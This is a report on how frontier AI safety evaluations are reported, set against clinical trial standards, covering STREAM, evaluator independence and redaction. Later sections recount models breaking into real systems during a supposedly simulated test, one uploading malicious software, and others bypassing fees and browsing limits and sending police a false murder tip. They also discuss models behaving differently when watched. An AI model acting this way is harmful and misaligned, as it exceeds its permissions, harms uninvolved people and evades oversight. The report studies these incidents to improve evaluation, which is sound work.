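| Meaning of the score | Whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges that would show this, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
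| Model version | Whether the tested version is the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | An estimate of the difference in ability, if the developer tested only other versions |
| Elicitation | A list of the methods | Detailed methods, with resource limits and sampling settings |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs as well |
| What would have changed the conclusion | The results or other evidence | Whether the developer registered this in advance |
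| Time to consider the results | Some statement about it | A rough figure |

A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets no credit for that criterion, because it doesn't meet the minimum requirement. According to STREAM, outsiders can properly scrutinise a test only if the report fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

However, a developer can get full credit without following good practice, for example by saying that it did not register its thresholds or by explaining why nobody checked the automated grader. This is reasonable for a reporting standard and resembles the "disclosed" level of the TOP guidelines. But a reader who sees a chart of high scores could easily mistake them for evidence that the model is safe, an interpretation that STREAM explicitly rejects.

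A more serious weakness is that the scoring covers only the tests in the report. To get full credit for interpretation, a developer must mention other important evidence, but it doesn't have to list every test it ran. It could run ten benchmarks, leave out the two with alarming results on the grounds that they were flawed, and still score well by describing the other eight perfectly. There is also no criterion on evaluators' conflicts of interest, though CONSORT 2025 has one for trials.

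### The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the audit is only a baseline. The auditors also chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to assess.

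No test can be subject to all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria the reports met at least partially on selected tests.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
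| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better in combination, with at least one partially meeting 16 of the 23 criteria and at least one fully meeting eight. On a virology test that all three developers used in some form, only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve quickly by copying one another. That seems right for details such as the number of questions, which a developer can often find in the benchmark's original paper.

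Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. Most notably, no report included sample questions, full details of elicitation, or an explanation of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without the first two, readers couldn't judge how hard the tests were or how hard the developer had tried to draw out the model's capabilities. These three items matter more than most of the others for a claim that a model is safe.

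Some of the omissions may be understandable. A sample question could reveal dangerous information or end up in training data, and details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one redacted question and letting an independent body check the elicitation. Failing to state which results would have led to a different conclusion is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had indicative thresholds for internal use, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how the results would combine into a higher risk level.

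Three examples in the audit show how much a missing detail can matter. In one, the Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When the auditors added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The auditors disclose a flaw in this comparison, which is that the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

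The o3 report used the easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran the harder version, in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have noted that it was departing from it. Still, the example shows why a report should discuss how the answer format affects scores.

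Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge and published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. With so few questions, the margin of error can be as large as 17 percentage points.

The audit has some weaknesses. All three auditors had helped write STREAM. Two independently assessed most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. STREAM is meant to minimise subjective judgement, but the auditors found they could not avoid it. Their paper explains how they settled disagreements but gives no figure for how often they agreed, although STREAM's criteria call for one when humans grade a test.

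Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies and considered any objections before finalising them. As of December 2026, the companies do not appear to have replied publicly, and nobody appears to have published a similar audit of this year's reports or a revised version of STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, so their audit is a poor guide to what current reports contain.

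### Rules for running a test

Other standards deal with matters that STREAM leaves out, mainly how to run a test and who should run it.

| | STREAM | International network's document | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Authors of model reports | Outside evaluators who run automated tests | Outside evaluators | All evaluators |
| Elicitation | Report the methods | Tune on separate questions and record what was discarded | Report tools and settings | Report settings and prompts |
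| Conflicts of interest | No criterion | Not covered | Disclose them, and accept no funding that depends on results | Disclose them |
| Control of the write-up | No criterion | Not covered | The evaluator keeps it | Not covered |
| Link to the decision to release | Five criteria | Outside its scope | No specific rule | General advice on purpose and context |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The network brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The document builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents, experiments on people or the interpretation of results.

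Its most useful advice addresses the problem of choosing the best of many prompts. Evaluators should divide the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning. The network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

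The split makes scores on small tests less precise. If the laboratory test has 100 questions, only about 25 will be left for the final score. A score of 48% on 25 questions has a 95% interval from about 28% to 68%, so it can't rule out that the model matches the experts' 62%. The same score on all 100 questions would have an interval from 38% to 58%. The document says that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a safety claim, an evaluator with few questions might do better to tune the prompts on a different but similar test.

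STREAM calls for the final method and the results of major variations, but not for the history of every attempt. Evaluators should also record each setting they tried, what they discarded and why. They should keep full logs of the model's answers and the automated grader's marks, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final. These records would help an auditor detect selective reporting, which may not be apparent from a polished model report.

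The logs can also show whether the score is misleading. A model may cheat by finding answers online, or change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. A company that hosts the model may run a less capable version to save money. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and compare early scores with published ones. The comparison can expose a technical fault, but it won't help much if the developer's published score is also too low.

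In its glossary, the network describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing.

### Rules for the evaluator

An outside evaluator depends on the developer for access, usually on terms set by a contract between them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over access or records could undermine the assessment. *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, known as AEF-1, is a standard and checklist for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

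SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard to its biosecurity tests. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes charges developers for the cost of testing, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses the funding, or lack of it, in each public report. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

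Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's score on those with its score on the rest. A much lower score on the secret questions would suggest that the others had leaked. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report alongside the developer's. This partly makes up for STREAM's biggest weakness, because the developer can't then hide an unwelcome outside result just by leaving it out of the model report.

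Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes funding and staff ties among the forum's twelve members and between them and the AI industry. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI. Such ties are common in a small field and don't show that anyone changed a result, but readers should know about them.

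In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules also have gaps. The check on employment misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. The forum could close these gaps by adding a few questions to its checklist.

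His point about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited to test the next model. Neither disclosure nor a ban on payment for favourable results removes this pressure, since every evaluator who needs access faces it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to developers, they would have less reason to please the companies they test.

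A developer that lets evaluators work inside the company may face stricter terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who have no other significant commercial business with AI developers. It also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Published disagreements would help readers more than a single agreed verdict, because evaluators can honestly differ about what a score means.

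*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a reporting template for many of the same facts. Evaluators state how the developer selected them, how they were paid, and how much access, time, and computing power they had. A model report could include such a card next to the STREAM criteria for each outside test.

### The Canadian advice on what to share

According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), members of the international network had earlier left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from its industry department (ISED), proposes that every evaluator report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes that the amount of detail depend on the risk, and that evaluators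 be allowed to withhold information that would help attackers or spoil the test.

This is much less specific than STREAM, but it applies to any kind of test and any evaluator. A government office testing a chatbot for public services could use it, whereas most of STREAM's criteria on threats would be irrelevant to that test.

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not show that it is better. ISED treats overlapping intervals as a sign that the difference between two scores may be due to chance, which can be too cautious when both models answer the same questions. If one model gets 77 right and the other gets those same 77 right plus ten more, the intervals overlap, but a standard test that compares the models question by question gives a p-value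 of 0.002. Evaluators who compare models should therefore also report how many questions each one got right that the other got wrong.

### Who enforces the standards

No one can enforce these standards the way a journal editor can enforce a reporting guideline. Developers can ignore STREAM, and the network's document and the Canadian post are only advice. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum can adopt AEF-1 for their own work but can't make a developer accept its terms.

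Governments have not filled the gap. In August 2026, the White House had a new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not plan to release it to the public, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

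These events also affect how STREAM handles sensitive details. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, which then vouches for them in the model report. The government institutes are obvious candidates for this role. But in June 2026 officials told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An institute that can't publish its findings may still be able to sign a short statement for a developer's report, but readers would have little to check it against.

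The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official requirement. The network notes that developers who follow it must show that their tests are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Other rules concern risks from models that companies use internally for weeks before release. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single standard for reporting those risks under the European code and two US state measures, SB 53 and RAISE.

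For now, an outside evaluator's main power is to refuse a job or publish a critical report. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if it thinks the safeguards against misuse of its tests are inadequate. The AI developer can then hire a less demanding evaluator or publish only its own results.

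## What safety evaluators should publish and what they should withhold

Medical reporting guidelines are written on the assumption that more detail makes a report better. Clinical researchers withhold patients' identities, but readers rarely need those to judge a result. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has a harder choice, because the details that could do harm are often the ones readers need, such as the test questions and the prompts that drew out the model's best answers.

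A safety evaluation report can be an information hazard, a risk of harm from publishing true information. Even if it contains no dangerous facts, it may show people which model to ask for them and how to ask.

Publishing the questions can also change a model's score without changing how dangerous the model is. Suppose a model scores 50% on a 200-question test, and 40 of the questions leak. If the developer trains the model on the leaked answers, even by accident, the score rises to about 60%. If the developer trains it to refuse those 40 questions, the score falls to about 40%.

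Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to print the findings without the full methods, and wanted the details to go only to scientists who needed them. Nobody had a working system for choosing those scientists. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both had been published by June 2012.

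### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) tries to settle in advance what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and the tiers reflect its members' early thinking. An asterisk marks information that may change tier depending on the results.

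| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general field, outline of methods, participants, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation\*, elicitation methods\* |
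| Private | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes government agencies | Ways to exploit a specific model\*, training data, private test questions |

An item can change tier because its danger depends on what the model can do. For example, a list of prompts seeking harmful advice is of little use to an attacker unless the prompts worked, in which case it is a set of instructions. When a model crosses a danger threshold, a developer may therefore publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the Forum want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because there is less to misuse and outsiders need to check the claim.

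That seems right, and it makes a report with little detail harder to justify when the developer says its model is harmless. Evaluators still have some reasons for secrecy, though, because some test questions are hazardous regardless of the model's score, and prompts that fail on this model may work on the next one.

The guidance is inconsistent about naming a vulnerable model. One passage supports naming a model that the public can already use, so that outside security experts can help. Another advises against disclosing which model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that discovers such a weakness in a released model could cite either passage.

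The Forum's placement of elicitation methods is its most doubtful. Many experts wanted these methods to be public, but the Forum found too little agreement and put them in the middle tier. It suggests that developers might publish the hours spent or the general approach, such as whether the model had tools. Those facts help, but readers need more to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, although CONSORT requires trials to report such details.

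### Five parts of an invented report

Suppose a developer recruits 80 people to test whether a model helps beginners find mistakes in laboratory work. The table sorts five parts of the developer's report.

| Part | Content | Tier | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Does the model help beginners find mistakes in laboratory procedures? | Public | Wording that gives away a dangerous part of the threat model |
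| Participant profile | Adults with a science degree, no laboratory experience and some experience with chatbots | Public | A worrying result, after which the developer might give less detail |
| Example task | Explain why a routine, harmless experiment failed | Public | A task with hazardous content, which belongs in one of the other tiers |
| Full threat model | Who might attack, by what steps, and which step the model would make easier | Trusted networks | A very severe threat, which should stay mostly private |
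| Specific vulnerability | A way to get past the safeguards of a named model | Private | A fix, or the end of a set period |

A member of the public could judge from this report whether 80 people were enough and whether they resembled the beginners the developer was worried about, but only someone in the trusted network could check whether finding mistakes in laboratory work is an important step in the attack.

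A short public summary of the threat model, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires, would help readers judge whether the participants were a sensible choice. The standard's example describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, which is enough detail for that judgment.

### Earning credit for a withheld item

A redacted sample question earns credit under STREAM if it still shows how complex the task is. The standard's own example hides the organism and the procedure, but notes give the length of the missing passages, about 1,050 words in all. The example also places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can tell that the test required long technical answers even though they can't see them.

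A developer can also withhold a whole item if an independent party has seen it and provides a statement for the model report. The developer must reasonably believe that publishing the item would be against the public interest, but STREAM does not have to flag the item as sensitive.

How useful this arrangement is depends on what the outside party is willing to say. In the invented report, an institute might write that it had read the full threat model and agreed that the laboratory task tested an important step. Public readers can't judge that for themselves, and a statement that the institute had only received the document wouldn't help them.

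### What withholding can hide

Withholding a test's methods hides any flaws in the test as well as dangerous information. If a study gave its 80 beginners only ten minutes with the model, a developer that withholds the detailed methods avoids criticism for the short session. The developer also decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it has an interest in looking safe. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it withheld details to prevent harm or to protect itself.

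Redactions can hide evidence that would change a reader's assessment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low. It published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

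A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion partly for the wrong reason. This matters for the next model, because limited ability offers less protection as models improve, while good monitoring might keep working. Anthropic may have had a sound motive for the cuts, since examples of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it, but the cuts also made the monitoring look better than it was.

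This is one case, and Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and did not have the deeper access that Anthropic has since given METR.

Another difference between the two versions is harder to justify on safety grounds, because the omitted information seems of little use to an attacker. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording matches the central estimate but leaves out the uncertainty, like a trial report that gives an average without its confidence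 interval.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

### An outside reader of the full version

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. By then, it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

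For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report, and further evidence on request. Seeing both drafts lets a reviewer judge the redactions as well as the argument. A review can also change what the public sees. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. Both versions of the review have an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see what METR changed.

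Giving evaluators deeper access does not necessarily make more evidence public. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This is probably because evaluators with more access base their conclusions on more sensitive material.

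The terms of that assessment were still better in one respect, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If a company can veto a whole review, the public may never learn that the review existed, just as journal readers never learned of many unfavourable antidepressant trials.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason not to rely on outside readers alone. An auditor can check a claim privately if everyone agrees how to check it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment of research speed had several plausible interpretations.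 Another team might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check because the evidence is redacted.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These ties did not stop it from publicly criticising Anthropic's monitoring, though they might have softened the criticism. The lack of authority is a more serious problem, because METR can tell readers that a redaction matters but can't restore the redacted evidence.

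### A reason and a date for each redaction

Readers can make better use of a redacted report if they know what kind of information is missing, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. This disclosure can be as short as one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For the assessment of research speed, where redactions mattered much more, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

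Anthropic described its redactions in that assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason covers two concerns, that helping rivals could cost Anthropic money and that it could make AI development faster and more dangerous. The reason also fits poorly with the Forum's tiers, which count other developers as part of the trusted network. If Anthropic gave a separate reason for each redaction, an outside reader of the full version could say which redactions were justified.

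The reason also helps to determine how long the secrecy should last:

| Reason for withholding | What the developer could publish now | When it could publish the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It would help an attacker make a weapon | A general description and an outside reader's statement | Perhaps never |
| It exposes a weakness in safeguards | The overall level of risk | After fixing the weakness |
| It would spoil the test | The number and type of questions, with one harmless example | When evaluators stop using the test |
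| It would help competitors | A rough figure or range | On a date set in advance |

The Forum already suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The time limit is risky if the vulnerability remains. A developer can't fix copies of a model that people have downloaded, so publishing the method after a year could give attackers a working exploit. It is safer to withhold that kind of information until there is a fix or an outside check that the method no longer works than to release it on a set date.

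Setting a date for publishing withheld material makes more sense for commercial secrets and for the evidence behind a general claim of safety. Publication after twelve months would be too late to affect the model's release, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. But outsiders could still check whether the developer's earlier reassurances were justified, and a developer that expects this has a reason to word its public report more carefully.

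## Where the comparison with clinical trials holds and where it fails

Nearly all the standards share five requirements, whether the study tests a drug, a sepsis alarm or a chatbot. Authors must identify exactly what they tested, specify the main outcome in advance, account for anything they left out, report uncertainty, and report harms. The table compares four kinds of study on these points.

| | Clinical trials (CONSORT 2025, CONSORT-AI) | Experiments on people who use AI (*Principles and Guidelines*) | Academic tests of models (VERSIO-AI) | Frontier safety tests (STREAM) |
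|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intervention | Enough detail to repeat the treatment, and the software version | Model version and prompts | Version, date, settings and tools | Version tested, safeguards and elicitation |
| Main outcome | Measure and time point, fixed in advance | One primary outcome, named in advance | No item | Score ranges that matter, and whether the developer set them in advance |
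| Exclusions | Losses in each group, with reasons, and unusable inputs | Rule-breakers stay in the main analysis | No item | No list of every test run |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals | Number of runs | Interval and number of runs |
| Harms | How investigators looked for harms and what they found | Harms such as loss of skill | No item | No criterion on harm during the test |

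These requirements also apply to AI evaluation because they don't depend on facts about bodies or drugs. Anyone who measures many outcomes and reports the best one will find false successes, and chance can affect the results from any finite set of patients or questions. Exclusions can also distort results in both fields. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on 100 tasks, 20 of the runs crash, and the agent solves 64 of the other 80. The developer can report 80% by excluding the crashed runs or 64% by counting them as failures, and the higher figure is fair only if the test, not the agent, caused the crashes. Readers need to know that 20 runs crashed and why, just as they needed to know that 20 patients stopped taking the useless drug.

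The gaps in the last two columns therefore have little to do with AI. STREAM could add a list of abandoned tests using CONSORT's wording almost unchanged. Other differences between trials and evaluations are more fundamental.

### A treatment that keeps changing

A drug keeps the same formula for decades, while developers replace an AI model within months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI for assuming "static interventions". The criticism is slightly unfair, because CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report whether the AI version changed during the trial, but its writers did leave out systems that keep learning.

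Medicine has ways to study treatments that change, such as the platform trial, which adds new treatments and drops failed ones as it runs, usually with a shared control group. Investigators generally compare each new treatment with control patients who enrolled over the same period, because ordinary care may have improved since the trial began. Evaluators can do the same by rerunning the old model alongside the new one. Suppose last year's model scored 60% and this year's scores 70%, but the software that organises the model's work has also improved. If last year's model scores 66% with the improved software, only 4 of the 10 points come from the new model. Evaluators can make this comparison only while the vendor still offers the old model.

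A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan that sets out in advance how its software may change and how the manufacturer will test each change. This suits a hospital alarm that is retrained every year better than a product built on another company's chatbot, because the manufacturer of that product may not control the underlying model.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate such products. Its discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The discussion paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much an incorrect output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined, according to its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that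 Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves.

So medicine can handle a changing treatment if someone controls or at least records the changes, but it has no remedy for results that go out of date within a year. Authors can reduce this problem by stating their claims narrowly, as in the reworded conclusion of the tenancy paper. *Principles and Guidelines* provides a template for stating the people, the AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison group and the period. A claim in that form will still be true after the vendor withdraws the model, though it may no longer help anyone choose a model.

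### Patients and benchmark questions

The confidence interval around a trial result applies to patients like those in the trial, whom the entry criteria describe. The scope of the interval around a benchmark score is less clear, because nobody drew the questions from a list of all relevant tasks. If a model solves 140 of 200 programming tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 76%. That range is reasonable for further tasks that the same people write in the same way, but not for the work that programmers do.

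Clinical trials, like AI evaluations, rarely use random samples. Investigators enrol people who come to the participating hospitals and agree to take part. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but not necessarily typical of all patients. Similarly, giving two models the same questions allows a fair comparison, even if the questions are unusual. Readers make a mistake when they treat a model's score as the share of real work it can do.

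Suppose the model solves 85% of short fixes and 10% of long projects. If 80% of the benchmark's tasks are short fixes and the rest are long projects, it scores 70%. At a company where half the tasks are long projects, it would solve about 48%. A manager can work this out if the report gives the results by type of task. Evaluators can also draw tasks at random from a defined population, such as every bug that customers reported to a company last year, which would be better sampling than in most clinical trials.

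### The average effect and the most a model can do

A clinical trial usually estimates a treatment's average effect, but a safety tester wants to know the most a model could do for a determined user. A low average therefore isn't reassuring.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts with a plain prompt, and in 30% when a determined user has good tools and spends a month on the prompts. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts with the plain prompt will probably see no successes (0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%). The usual 95% upper limit for zero successes in 20 attempts is about 14%, less than half the determined user's success rate. More attempts with the plain prompt would only measure the plain-prompt rate more precisely. Three successes in 300 attempts, for example, would give an interval of about 0.3% to 3%.

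The gap can be large. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's work on certain agentic tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

Medical researchers sometimes look for limits too. In early trials of cancer drugs, investigators often raise the dose in steps until the side effects become too severe. A dose is a single quantity, side effects usually increase with it, and investigators can tell from patients' reactions when to stop. But prompts, tools and training methods can't be put in such an order, and an evaluator has no sign that she has reached the model's limit.

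Trials that aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one are a better guide. CONSORT 2025 (Hopewell and colleagues) has authors state whether their trial tests for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. The distinction matters because a sloppy non-inferiority trial can make a worse drug look as good as the old one. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike. Some investigators therefore add a placebo group to check that their trial can detect a difference between the old drug and no drug.

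A safety evaluator could run a similar check. A colleague trains a copy of the model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and the evaluator, who doesn't know the password, tries to elicit it. If she fails, her finding that the original model lacks a dangerous ability is weak evidence. If she succeeds, she has only modest reassurance, because a planted ability may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training.

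### Models that suspect a test

Even blinded patients know that they are in a trial. This does limited damage because it affects both groups. If being watched makes everyone take better care of themselves, and success rates rise from 50% and 60% to 60% and 70%, the difference is still 10 points. Most tests of a model's behaviour have no control group, so the effect of being watched doesn't cancel out. A model that misbehaves in 8% of real tasks but 2% of tests will get a score of 2%.

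Recent evidence suggests that models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the setting was simulated.

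Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which makes the 30% hard to interpret. They might behave better on the real internet, in which case the test exaggerates the danger, or they might conveniently conclude that the real internet is simulated too, as Mythos 5 had done.

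A model's statements about being tested are also a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with different evidence about whether the setting was real. Clearer signs of a real setting made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

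Evaluators can't reliably hide a test from a model, but they can vary how much the setting looks like a test and measure whether the behaviour changes. This is probably the closest available substitute for blinding, and evaluators could report how often the behaviour occurs in each setting. The method still misses situations that nobody thought to build. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

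### Harm done during a test

The same incidents show that an evaluation, like a trial, can hurt people while it is running. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of lesser misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

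One of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent the tip to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

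Drug trials have rules for reporting adverse events, which are any harmful medical occurrences during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. The US regulation *IND safety reporting*, published in the eCFR, requires the company running a trial to tell the FDA and all participating investigators about any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected, within 15 days of determining that it qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company must tell the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. It must also compare each case with similar earlier ones.

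The murder tip would not have counted as serious under the drug rules, where the term covers outcomes such as death, disability and admission to hospital. The nine days between discovery and notice would also have met the 15-day limit. Most of the delay was the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic discovered the tip, and neither of the drug deadlines starts until the company has information. That late start matters less in a trial, because doctors see the patients regularly and patients complain, whereas the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect an AI company.

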